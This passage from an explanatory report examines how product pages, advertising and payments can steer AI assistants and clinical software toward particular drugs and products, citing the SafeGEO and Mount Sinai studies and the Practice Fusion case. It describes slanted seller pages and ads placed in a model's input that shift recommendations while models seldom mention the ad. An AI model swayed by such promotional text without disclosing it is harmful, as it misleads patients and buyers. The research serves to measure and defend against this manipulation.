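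### When a seller rewrites its own page

A drug company that follows the law will not invent three independent sources, but it does write its own product page. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage one such page can do when all the others are truthful. They wrote 600 shopping questions about six kinds of product, none of them medicines: baby monitors, air purifiers, headphones, office chairs, carry-on backpacks and software for transcribing meetings.

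ChatGPT's shopping tool collected candidate products and web pages for each question. GPT-5.5 then listed the buyer's firm requirements and softer preferences, which the researchers used to rank the products by fit. People checked 60 of the cases. For each question, the researchers picked three products that were not the best match and, for one product at a time, rewrote a single page in the seller's favor. The product's real features stayed the same. They tried 22 versions of the rewriting. Some only left out an important limitation, while others made unsupported claims or presented the seller's page as independent advice.

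The most useful part of Wen and colleagues' design is an honest version of the rewritten page, which used the same ten-line layout but contained only supported claims and kept the important limitation. In the experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, a page could gain visibility because an edit made it either clearer or less true. By comparing the honest and dishonest versions, Wen and colleagues could separate the effect of slanted content from that of tidy formatting.

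The slanted pages increased how often the unsuitable product reached the top three recommendations by up to 83.2 percentage points, and how often a recommendation broke one of the buyer's firm requirements by up to 63.8 points. These are the largest effects the researchers found, so a typical slanted page would do less.

These numbers look far worse than the 6.9% for health in the search experiment, but the two studies measured different things. In SafeGEO, the target was already one of the products being compared and only had to reach the top three. In the search experiment, the target was an unknown brand that had to get into an answer that might otherwise have named none. A prescription drug in an established class is closer to the SafeGEO case, because the assistant already has a short list of approved drugs to compare.

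For a patient, a firm requirement might be that a drug is safe in pregnancy or does not interact with another medicine. A product page that doesn't disclose that a drug fails such a requirement could lead an assistant to recommend the wrong drug, just as a seller's page in the experiment could hide that a feature came only with the most expensive plan. However, US law requires drug makers to include risks on their product pages, and assistants can check those pages against the approved labeling. Air purifiers have no equivalent protections, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with medicines to learn how much these protections help.

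The closest test involving drugs was of advertising. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) reports that a labeled advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

### One product for almost every patient

In *Large Language Models Show Product Name Convergence in Drug Recommendations*, published in *Nature Health* in October, Sato and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences that models show without being given a seller's page. According to Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, the team from Osaka Metropolitan University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas created more than 177,000 fictional patients. The patients covered 123 disease-drug combinations and varied in demographic and socioeconomic characteristics.

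Each prompt named the disease and the active ingredient, the chemical that produces a medicine's effect. The model therefore had to choose among products containing the same drug, not decide which drug suited the patient. For a migraine patient who needed sumatriptan, for example, it would choose between Imitrex, the original brand, and the other approved sumatriptan products. Each ingredient had an average of 5.5 FDA-approved products.

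The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Meta's Llama 4, and MedGemma, an open Google model for medical uses. Together the models gave about 880,000 recommendations, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement by JST, the Japanese agency that funded the work. Pace (2026) reports in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi* that the researchers asked for three products each time.

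For a given disease and ingredient, a single product received an average of 97.5% of first choices. An even split would have given each product about a fifth. Different models also mostly put the same product first. They tended to choose the original brand over generics, which other companies may sell once the patent has expired.

Some of this concentration is expected, because the prompts for one combination differed only in the details of the patient, and a model tends to answer similar prompts in the same way. A patient's age or sex also gives little reason to prefer one manufacturer's sumatriptan to another's. But a patient with little money has a good reason to want the cheapest version. If the models' first choice was nearly always the same product, even for patients with different socioeconomic characteristics, then what those patients could afford can have had little effect on the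 choice.

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so two models can favor the same brand without the second answer adding any new evidence. A patient who gets a brand name from ChatGPT and checks it with Claude may still take the agreement as confirmation.

The preference probably comes from training. Llama 4 and MedGemma search the web only if a developer connects them to a search tool, yet the models recommended much the same products. Pace reports that they tended to overlook recently approved medicines and sometimes recommended products no longer on sale, as one would expect if they relied on old text. A search for current products could correct these errors.

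The study provides less evidence about a drug company's most valuable goal, which is to have its drug chosen over a competitor's different drug. A model that always names Imitrex when the prompt asks for sumatriptan may still show no preference for sumatriptan over other migraine medicines. The main harm of naming the brand is its higher price. The medical stakes are usually low because the FDA requires a generic to have the same active ingredient as the original and to work the same way.

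### What the cost estimate means

The researchers estimated that if patients received the products the models recommended instead of the current mix, pharmacies' annual cost of buying the drugs would rise by $55.6 million across the prescriptions analyzed. Wanjek describes this as "roughly eleven times the original total", which could refer to either the increase or the new total.

If the new total is eleven times the original cost, the $55.6 million rise is ten times the original, so the cost would go from $5.56 million to about $61.2 million. If the rise itself is eleven times the original, the cost would go from about $5.05 million to about $60.7 million. Either way, a little over $5 million of drugs would cost about $61 million.

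Pace describes the same $55.6 million as a rise of just over 1%, which would put the original cost at about $5.5 billion. The two accounts cannot both be right. JST describes the possible increase as marked, which fits an elevenfold change much better than a 1% one, but the agency gives no amount.

A large multiple is plausible for these products, because an original brand can cost many times as much as its generics. It would not apply to US drug spending as a whole, much of which goes to medicines that have no generic. The estimate also assumes that every prescription follows the model's first choice, but US pharmacists can usually substitute a generic for a prescribed brand unless the doctor rules it out. Pharmacy purchase costs leave out the rebates that manufacturers later pay to insurers, so the figure does not show what patients or insurers would end up paying.

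The researchers also told the models to prioritize cheaper or generic products. The recommendations shifted somewhat toward those products but were still concentrated on a small number. A patient who asks for the cheapest version may therefore get a better answer than one who doesn't mention cost, but asking does not make a model compare everything on the market.

### Whether marketing made the brands famous

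Most products the models favored were brands that ranked high in Google searches or had their own Wikipedia pages. The headline of Wanjek's article suggests that marketing may explain this pattern. That is possible, but search rank and Wikipedia pages don't measure marketing, and there are other good explanations.

One is the brand's age. While its patent lasts, an original brand is usually the only version of the drug on sale, so trial reports, textbooks, news stories and patients' posts may all use its name. So much text could give the brand a high Google ranking, a Wikipedia page and a strong association in a language model even if the company never advertised. The models' neglect of recently approved products is consistent with this explanation.

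The form of the question may also matter. A brand has its own name, whereas several companies may sell a generic under the ingredient's name. A model asked to name a product may choose "Imitrex" because "sumatriptan" seems to repeat the question. Part of the preference for brands would then reflect how people name medicines rather than their opinions of them.

The results weaken one innocent explanation, that the models simply repeat what doctors prescribe. According to Pace, the models tended to neglect the products that doctors prescribe most often. Text on the web does not represent products in proportion to their use. People may write far more about an expensive brand that few patients still take than about the generic that most of them use.

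Marketing could still explain some of this. Drug companies pay for trials, publish websites and seek press coverage, and their television advertisements lead people to discuss brands online. The resulting text can become training data. But companies tend to promote their newest, most profitable or already successful products, so marketing spending is correlated with many other things that affect how much people write about a drug.

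Researchers can isolate the effect of a name by changing only the name. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues earlier swapped brand and generic drug names in medical exam questions and compared how well models did, in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. Any change in performance must come from the name, because the correct answer stays the same. This kind of test can show that a model reacts to a brand name, but not whether advertising, medical journals or ordinary conversation caused that reaction.

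A comparison over time would better isolate the effect of promotion. Suppose a developer collects training text for two successive versions of a model, and a company sharply increases its promotion of brand A in between. Brand A's share of first choices rises from 40% to 55%, while the share of a similar brand with steady promotion rises from 40% to 48%. If the two brands would otherwise have followed the same path, the extra promotion accounts for 7 points of brand A's 15-point rise. That assumption is hard to defend if the company increased promotion because it had good new trial results, since those results would also have added to the text about the drug.

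The most convincing evidence would come from experiments that train models on promotional text. Researchers could invent pairs of drugs with identical trial results and choose one drug from each pair at random. They would then continue training an open model on neutral descriptions of both drugs, plus promotional articles about the chosen one. If the model recommended the promoted drugs more often with its web search switched off, the promotional text would be the cause. Varying the number of articles would show how much promotional text it takes to change the model's recommendations. The result might not apply directly to the largest models, because any one company's articles make up a much smaller part of their training text.

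Researchers could then give the same models web pages to use in their answers, including pages slanted in favor of the drug that was not promoted in training. Chen, Ren and colleagues used invented brands that the models had learned nothing about, while Sato and colleagues studied products the models already knew. A real drug company usually has both an existing reputation and new web content. An experiment that varied both could show whether a new page can overcome a rival's fame, and whether a famous brand gains anything more from its own page.

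## Advertisements in consumer chatbots and their effect on drug choice

A company that rewrites its web pages or builds a brand's reputation can't be sure that an assistant will pass on its message. An advertiser has more control because it pays to put its own message under the answer. OpenAI sells this space in ChatGPT, which reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). By the end of August 2026, the advertising business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

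### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

OpenAI began testing ads with US adults on February 9, 2026. The system at first selected ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats, and the user's earlier responses to ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

By October, ChatGPT's ad selection had several stages. According to EconoTimes, software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings) and uses both to look for ads that might fit. A language model that OpenAI trained for the task then interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), this model takes into account what the user has been trying to do over several messages. A person who asks about blurred vision, then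 about glasses, and then only "how much would that cost?" could therefore see an optician's ad.

Other programs check whether each candidate ad is eligible and relevant, apply OpenAI's rules and the advertiser's budget, and remove duplicates. An auction then decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. OpenAI describes it to advertisers as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. Advertisers set the most they will pay for a click or a thousand views, and OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 per click.

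In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a score for how well the ad fits the conversation. Suppose a supplement seller bids $5 with a relevance score of 0.4, for a result of 2.0, and an optician bids $4 with a relevance score of 0.8, for a result of 3.2. The optician wins despite the lower bid. It pays $2.50 (2.0 ÷ 0.8), the lowest bid that would have matched the supplement seller's result.

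A final check can block an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, which appears below the reply.

OpenAI runs its ad system on services, models and code separate from those that write the answer. It does this so that a slow or broken ad system does not delay the reply, and to make it easier to keep the promise that ads do not influence answers. The ad system reads the conversation, but the model that writes the answer does not receive the ad. OpenAI says that this model also has no information about which ad is on the user's screen.

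Outsiders cannot inspect the code, although they can compare answers from accounts with and without ads. In March OpenAI reported that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users dismissed few ads. Those figures describe how people felt about the service, and they would look the same even if ads had changed the answers, because users rarely know what the answer would otherwise have been.

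### What advertisers control and what they learn

At first OpenAI worked directly with a small group of advertisers. It has since added the agency groups Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP, and has begun to let businesses buy ads themselves. The agencies help with budgets, bids and wording, while OpenAI controls where each ad appears. Publicis also owns one of the health agencies that advise drug companies on chatbots, so a client could buy both advertising and advice on web content from the same group.

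Advertisers do not fully control the wording either. OpenAI has introduced an automated tool that can modify headlines, translate text and change the web address an ad leads to, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). Rewording is riskier in a health ad than in one for a meal kit, because a small change, such as replacing "may help with" with "treats", can change the medical claim. A health company's lawyers may have approved only one exact sentence for that reason.

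In the February test, advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. They now also see what they spent, the average price they paid and the number of conversions, which are purchases, bookings or other actions that follow an ad. To count conversions, an advertiser can add code called a pixel to its website to report visitors' actions to OpenAI, or send the same information from its own servers.

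OpenAI does not give advertisers access to chats, chat history or personal details, but a click on an ad can still reveal something about the user. If a hospital shows an ad only in conversations about heart care, it can guess that anyone who clicks the ad was asking about that topic. If the visitor then fills in an appointment form, the hospital can link that guess to their name.

### From no health ads to approved health advertisers

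When the test began, OpenAI did not allow ads near sensitive or regulated topics, including health and mental health. In rule changes that Southern reported in August, it replaced this exclusion with two narrower controls, one on who may advertise and one on which conversations ads may appear in.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, restricts ads for regulated medical products and services and for claims to prevent, diagnose or treat illness. OpenAI may approve US advertisers case by case in nine categories:

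- hospitals and urgent care clinics
- health insurers
- dentists
- opticians and other eye care
- medical tests and other diagnostic products
- medical devices, wearables and apps for consumers
- supplements
- cosmetic procedures that are minimally invasive
- campaigns that raise awareness of a disease but do not argue for a policy

The list does not include prescription drugs, non-prescription medicines, pharmacies or online clinics, although an online clinic might qualify through another category, such as testing. The table applies the policy to invented examples.

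| Proposed US advertisement | Position under the November policy |
|---|---|
| A brand-name migraine tablet | Not in a permitted category |
| A campaign on recognizing migraine that names no drug | OpenAI may approve it |
| A hospital's headache clinic | OpenAI may approve it |
| A magnesium supplement | OpenAI may approve it, but not with unsupported health claims |
| An experimental migraine implant | Prohibited |
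| A diet pill with unsubstantiated claims | Prohibited |

Disease awareness campaigns are the clearest way for drug makers to advertise under OpenAI's policy, since an ad about migraine can help sell a migraine drug without naming it. OpenAI could still refuse these ads, because the policy also allows it to exclude advertisers whose main business is in a restricted category such as health care. For drug companies, OpenAI's approval decisions will therefore matter more than the policy's list of restricted categories.

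The landing page must follow the same rules as the ad. A disease awareness ad may not lead straight to a page that promotes a prescription drug, just as a food delivery ad may not lead to alcohol delivery. However, many unbranded sites link to the company's product site. The rule clearly covers the page where the user arrives, but it is much less clear whether it covers a drug page one click further on.

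Cosmetic procedures raise a similar difficulty. Wrinkle injections are minimally invasive, but they contain botulinum toxin, a prescription drug. A clinic might advertise the treatment under a permitted category even though the drug's maker could not advertise the drug.

OpenAI generally prohibits health care ads outside the United States. By August, it had extended ChatGPT advertising to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, but without the categories of health ads it allows in the United States.

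The second control depends on the conversation. OpenAI does not place ads in a chat about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or about significant mental distress in a specific person. It also considers how central the subject is to the discussion, so an ad may still appear in a chat that mentions such a subject only in passing. OpenAI may still withhold ads when a user presents a personal problem as fiction or education.

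An ad might appear under a general question such as "How do triptans differ from each other?" but should not appear under "My mother has just learned that she has breast cancer." It is harder to say whether one should appear under "Which drug is best for my migraine?", because the policy does not define "sensitive condition" and many people would not consider migraine one. Outsiders could check compliance with the February rule more easily, because any ad under a question about migraine would have broken it. Today, such an ad might be a mistake, or it might mean that OpenAI does not consider migraine a sensitive condition.

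The rule also keeps health advertisers out of many of the conversations they most want to reach. WebMD Ignite's first ChatGPT campaign, which Pennic reports is already running, promotes heart care at an academic medical center. The people most likely to need that care have a heart condition or a relative with one, but ads can't appear in many of the conversations where they mention it. The ads have to reach them when they ask something less personal, such as which local hospitals treat heart disease. The agency is testing which permitted conversations, wording and locations work best.

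OpenAI reviews most advertisers, ads and landing pages with automated systems, including language models, and refers some decisions to people based on severity and risk. It acknowledges that no review system is perfect and has a procedure for ads that pass review by mistake. An ad shown in the wrong conversation can go unnoticed for longer, because a user who sees one under a question about an illness may not know that the rules prohibit it there.

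### How other assistants handle advertising

Google's long-standing search advertising rules are more permissive about medicines than OpenAI's. Certified drug makers can advertise prescription drugs in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, with exceptions such as opioid painkillers. Google now also writes AI Overviews for most medical searches. Pennic cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found an overview in 90% of treatment-related searches. An American who searches Google for a migraine drug can therefore find a drug maker's ad and an AI-written summary on the same page. OpenAI's current list does not allow that combination in ChatGPT.

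Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, except those about health, to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram. These ads can appear far from the conversation that prompted them, so users would find it harder to connect the two.

### The Mount Sinai experiment

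Like other ads, an ad under a chatbot's answer can influence the person who reads it, but it might also influence the answer itself. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested this second effect in *Ad-verse Effects*, published in The Lancet Digital Health on November 11, 2026. The researchers did most of their work at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York.

Researchers tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in the versions available in February 2026, on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each model received a case either alone or with a real drug advertisement immediately before it. The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a summary for doctors by Jeannot (2026). The ad was labeled as paid and described the product without asking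 the model to recommend it.

The researchers analyzed 258,559 responses. The models chose the drug in question 35% of the time without an ad and 47.6% of the time with one, a rise of 12.7 points before rounding. This is equivalent to the ad changing about one in five of the answers that would otherwise have named another drug.

The size of the effect varied greatly by developer. All three Gemini models moved by more than 20 points. OpenAI's models moved by between 3 and 18 points, and the three most advanced Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. The earlier search experiment with invented products produced a similar contrast on health questions, where Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the products most often and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Both tests suggest that developers can train models to resist promotional text. All the developers have released newer models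 since February, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

In four combinations of model and drug, the share of answers choosing the advertised drug rose from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure. An ad with only a small effect could cause such a complete reversal, so the reversal does not show that the ad overwhelmed the medical evidence. Suppose a model rates drug A very slightly above drug B for a certain patient. It may choose A in all of a hundred repeated answers. If an ad moves B very slightly ahead, the model may then choose B every time. Sato and colleagues found that a single product received 97.5% of first choices, which suggests that models often repeat the same choice in this way.

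Complete reversals were also rare, occurring in four of a possible 396 pairings of model and case (12 models and 33 cases). The 12.7-point average therefore combines pairings in which the ad had no effect with others in which it had a large effect.

The study's 258,559 responses cover 396 pairings of model and case, or about 650 responses per pairing across all versions of the experiment. This repetition gives a precise measure of how a model reacts to those cases, but much less information about how it would react to the thousands of conditions and drugs that the researchers did not include.

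### What the models wrote about the ads

In part of the study, the models explained their choices in their own words. Shryock reports that they mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of these responses, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' expressed confidence did not change when an ad was present, so a reader could not have used their tone as a warning.

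Opus 4.6 mentioned ads most often and showed no clear shift, but two models are too few to establish that detecting an ad reduces its effect on a model. A model can also mention an ad and still be influenced by it.

When models chose the advertised drug, their answers repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% when they chose another drug. Part of this gap would exist even if the ads had no influence, because a model that chose the drug for other reasons may well cite the same facts, such as that it reduces hospital stays. The 52.7% figure is consistent with models borrowing from the ad, but it does not measure how much they borrowed. A fairer comparison would be with answers that recommended the same drug when no ad was present.

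### Suitable drugs and hidden preferences

The ads mostly shifted recommendations among clinically acceptable treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. Omar told Shryock that the influence "could be easy to miss in typical research evaluations", because the usual tests measure only whether an answer agrees with medical guidance. A model could pass such a test with and without the ad while recommending different drugs.

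The lack of a clear increase is somewhat reassuring about safety, but the study may have included too few suitable cases to detect a small one. It also used real ads that companies had written under existing advertising law, and a dishonest ad for a worthless product might work better or worse.

A shift from one acceptable drug to another can still leave a patient worse off. Two preventive migraine drugs may both be consistent with guidelines, but one may be a cheap generic and the other an expensive brand, or one may cause drowsiness that matters to a bus driver. A doctor who knows the patient can weigh these differences. If the model favors one drug because of an ad, its recommendation doesn't take them into account, although the explanation will probably sound medical.

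The comparison of 47.6% with 35% also does not show why the ads worked. The advertising claims may have influenced the models, or the models may have favored a drug because its name appeared just before the question. Testing the models with a neutral paragraph about the same drug, taken from its approved labeling, would distinguish these explanations. If the neutral paragraph changed the models' choices just as much, developers would have to worry about any text that mentions one drug and not its competitors, including a question from a patient who has heard of only one.

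Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that users can counter this kind of influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in 12 models. A user request for a table, about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long, removed the effect in every model, but this remedy did not apply in a test with harmful sponsored products. A table makes the model set out the alternatives, so it should help most when several options are reasonable, as in most of the Mount Sinai cases. Nobody yet knows whether it would work for drug ads.

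The researchers did not study patients or doctors, so they cannot say whether the altered answers would change prescriptions, costs or health. Each test contained one ad and one question, while a real user may ask follow-up questions and learn about the other options. Shryock reports that grants from the US National Institutes of Health partly funded the work, but Jeannot reports no funding. Neither mentions money from a drug or AI company.

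### Where advertising text can still reach a model

The researchers put the ad into the model's input, directly before the case. OpenAI says it avoids this in ChatGPT. If its system works as described, the ad under an answer cannot have changed that answer, and the 12.7-point effect does not apply to ordinary ChatGPT ads. Prescription drugs, the products in the main experiment, are also not eligible for those ads. The experiment shows what could happen if a developer let ads into the model's input, which is a reason for developers to keep them out.

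Advertising text can still reach a model by other routes, most simply when the user supplies it. ChatGPT has a button for asking about an ad, which works much like pasting a link into the conversation. A user can also paste the text of a clinic's promotional email or upload a photograph of a magazine ad. In these cases the user knows about the ad and has asked the model to discuss it, so some influence on the reply is natural. But if the same user later asks "what else could I take for migraine?", the ad will normally still be part of the text the model processes. This is close to the setup in the experiment, although by then the user may no longer be thinking about the ad.

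OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents as a test in September 2026. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The separation between ads and answers protects the ChatGPT conversation the user just left, but the sponsor's agent writes the answers in the new one. If OpenAI opened this format to its approved health advertisers, a hospital's agent could discuss heart surgery with a patient, and a supplement seller's agent could discuss sleep. A user might easily mistake the agent for ChatGPT because both answer in the same chat format.

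Drug advertising can also reach a chatbot less visibly, through the web pages it retrieves. Medical news sites sell advertising, including to drug makers. When an assistant fetches an article from such a site, software has to separate the article from the menus, banners and sponsored paragraphs around it. If the software keeps a sponsored paragraph, the model receives advertising text alongside medical information, perhaps without the label a human visitor would see. This could happen even in an assistant that carries no ads, and OpenAI's ban on prescription drug ads would not prevent it, because the advertiser dealt only with the news site.

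Assistants that operate a web browser for the user are more exposed to ads. To compare prices or book an appointment, they may process whole pages as a person would see them, including the ads. An assistant that searches Google for a migraine drug could process a drug maker's ad along with the search results. Researchers could measure the effect by giving an assistant the same pages with and without the ads.

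The remaining way for sponsors to reach users is through health apps that other companies build on models licensed from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The app's owner writes the instructions that come before each user's question and could include a sponsor's message in them. OpenAI's promise about ads covers ChatGPT, so a patient using such an app would depend on the rules and honesty of the app's owner. The same applies to doctors who use specialized medical software, and drug companies help pay for some of that software.

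## Payments to influence the software doctors use

A drug company that pays the maker of medical software can reach doctors while they decide what to prescribe. The best-documented case, which predates today's chatbots, involves Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied electronic health record software to tens of thousands of doctors and other health workers. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, partly over a pain alert that an opioid maker had paid for.

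Practice Fusion's software was free for doctors, and the company earned part of its income by building alerts for drug companies. These alerts were a form of clinical decision support, meaning messages that suggest a test, question or treatment to a doctor based on the current patient's record.

### How an opioid maker bought an alert

Practice Fusion admitted the details in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which calls the buyer "Pharma Co. X". A later Department of Justice announcement identifies the buyer as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

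Purdue sold extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours. Its leading product was labeled only for severe pain that needed long-term, round-the-clock treatment and that other treatments could not control. By 2015, doctors worried about addiction were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion offered Purdue an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and at those on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for Purdue. The companies had earlier discussed an alert to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse but did not pursue it.

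A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. That is roughly 9 to 12 times the $959,700 in the eventual contract. The employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. Practice Fusion understood that selling alerts on the basis of their expected return was unlawful. It also added a research study to the proposal, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

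The contract, which took effect in March 2016, promised that the alert would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. Purdue's marketing staff nevertheless helped edit the drafts and asked for extended-release opioids to be added to the treatment options. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change. Two weeks after the contract began, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline that preferred non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and advised doctors who did prescribe opioids to start with immediate-release ones. The alert's designers read the guideline but left out its recommendations.

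The finished product had three parts. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten. The second suggested a questionnaire about the pain if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and opioids. The menu presented the opioid entry, which mentioned extended-release drugs, as equal to the others, even for patients with milder pain who had never taken an opioid.

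The menu named no brand, but Purdue could expect most of the benefit because, by its own account to Practice Fusion, it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids.

### What happened to prescribing

The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Health workers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the alert caused, because doctors who treat more people in pain would both see more alerts and prescribe more opioids. Practice Fusion accepted the Justice Department's conclusion that the alert led to additional prescriptions, but the Statement of Facts gives no estimate of how many.

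At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also reported that 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterward, the lowest share among the five treatment types it compared. These patients may have had the hardest pain to treat, so the result doesn't prove that the drugs worked less well. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting had reservations about the program and considered pausing it, but the program continued for more than two years.

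### The Anti-Kickback Statute and the False Claims Act

Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion under the Anti-Kickback Statute, a criminal law against paying for medical business, rather than under the rules on drug advertising. They first had to identify a payment, which can be anything of value, and in this case it was the money from Purdue. The law also applies to the payer, and Purdue later pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate it through the same payments, according to VermontBiz's *Purdue Pharma pleads guilty to felonies related to marketing of prescription opioids*.

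The payment must also be meant to induce someone to buy, order or recommend a product, or to arrange for others to do so, and the people involved must act knowingly and willfully. The Statement of Facts describes higher opioid sales as "a purpose" of the deal. Federal appeals courts have generally held that one improper purpose is enough, even if the payment was also for real work. The payment can be illegal even if the recommendation is medically sound and nobody follows it.

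Finally, the product must be one that a federal health program, such as Medicare or Medicaid, may pay for at least in part. Most widely used prescription drugs meet this condition, but a supplement that customers buy with their own money generally would not.

A kickback can also lead to liability under the False Claims Act, as Chambers notes. This civil law lets the government recover money from anyone who submits a false claim for payment or causes another person to submit one. If a software maker takes money to recommend brand A, a doctor follows the recommendation, and a pharmacy bills Medicare, the kickback can make the pharmacy's claim false even though the pharmacy supplied what the doctor ordered. The software maker and drug company can be liable for causing the false claim. The government can seek three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. Federal appeals courts have disagreed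 about whether the government must prove that the doctor would not have written the prescription without the kickback. Evidence of how strongly software influences doctors could therefore matter more in a civil case than in a criminal one.

Practice Fusion's settlement consisted of $26 million in criminal fines and forfeitures and $118.6 million in civil payments, of which about $113.4 million went to the federal government, according to the law firm Dorsey (2020). The civil part also covered 13 other sponsored-alert deals and claims about the software's certification, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*. The opioid alert therefore accounted for only part of the $145 million. The case was the Justice Department's first criminal action against a health records company, according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record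 Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020).

The settlement did not end sponsored alerts. It required Practice Fusion to set up a program to review its current and future ones, with an outside overseer for three years, according to a filing by its parent company, Veradigm (2020).

### An AI search tool paid for by drug advertising

OpenEvidence, a Miami company, offers doctors a free AI tool that answers medical questions with summaries and links to research. More than half of American physicians use it regularly, according to *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald. By the company's count, doctors asked it 30 million questions in one month in spring 2026. They see ads, many from drug companies, during the roughly five seconds they wait for an answer. OpenEvidence told the newspaper that it shows ads on 5% of questions.

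The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with OpenEvidence's reported income. MedCity News (2026) reported in February that the company was earning more than $100 million a year by selling ads to drug companies. Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*, a report for investors, estimates ad prices at $70 to $150 or more per thousand views. At $150 per thousand, one ad on 5% of 30 million monthly questions would bring in $225,000 a month, or $2.7 million a year. Even an ad on every question would bring in only $54 million a year. Prices may be far higher than Sacra estimates, doctors may see several ads at once, or drug companies may buy other kinds of promotion. Whatever the explanation, the 5% figure is a poor guide to how much OpenEvidence depends on drug companies.

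In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) promises that advertisers can never influence answers and describes the answer and ad systems as "fully unconnected". The policy also permits contextual advertising, which matches an ad to what the user is asking or reading about, so the ad system needs some information about the topic. The promise about answers can still hold if information travels only from the question to the ad system, as OpenAI describes for ChatGPT. The policy also permits native advertisements, which imitate the content around them, although OpenEvidence says it clearly marks all ads. The policy does not provide for an outside audit.

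Outsiders would find it hard to detect a commercial slant by comparing answers. For their review *OpenEvidence* (2026), University of Toronto library staff Martyniuk and McNeil requested an in-depth report on cervical screening from the tool twice, about a month apart. The first report cited 13 references and the second cited 23. A researcher looking for the effect of an ad campaign would have to separate it from this ordinary variation. The reports also had no named authors to disclose links to industry. UpToDate, an older reference service for doctors, names its authors and publishes their disclosures, but it costs $579 a year.

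OpenEvidence defends advertising as the way to offer the same service to doctors in small practices and large hospitals. The Miami Herald reports that studies, including one by Mayo Clinic researchers, have found its answers generally accurate. Accurate answers can still favor one of several suitable drugs, and ads in the model's input caused this kind of slant in the Mount Sinai experiment. The separation OpenEvidence has promised would keep ads out of its model's input.

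An ad can influence a doctor even if it doesn't affect the tool's answer. EBSCO, which sells a competing subscription tool, argues that doctors are wrong to believe their training protects them from marketing, and that they should refuse tools that show drug ads. ACCME, which accredits doctors' continuing education in the United States, also publicized a call to keep AI decision support free of advertising, in *When the Algorithm Teaches*. Prasad's *Which AI will Medical Doctors Use?* warns that advertisers may not want a tool to discuss their drugs' shortcomings. The tool could avoid discussing them even without an improper contract, because a company that depends on drug advertising has a reason not to offend its largest customers.

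OpenEvidence is now moving into the part of doctors' software where Practice Fusion's alert appeared. On December 3, 2026, it announced that any American hospital or practice could connect the tool to its health records for free, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026). Six months after the tool was connected at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, more than 60% of questions there drew on the patient's record, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026).

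The doctor still starts the exchange by asking a question, whereas Practice Fusion's alert appeared without the doctor asking for it. But if advertisers could also use the record to choose when an ad appears, they could reach a doctor while a suitable patient was in the room. Pennic does not report that OpenEvidence offers this.

### The rule for medical journals

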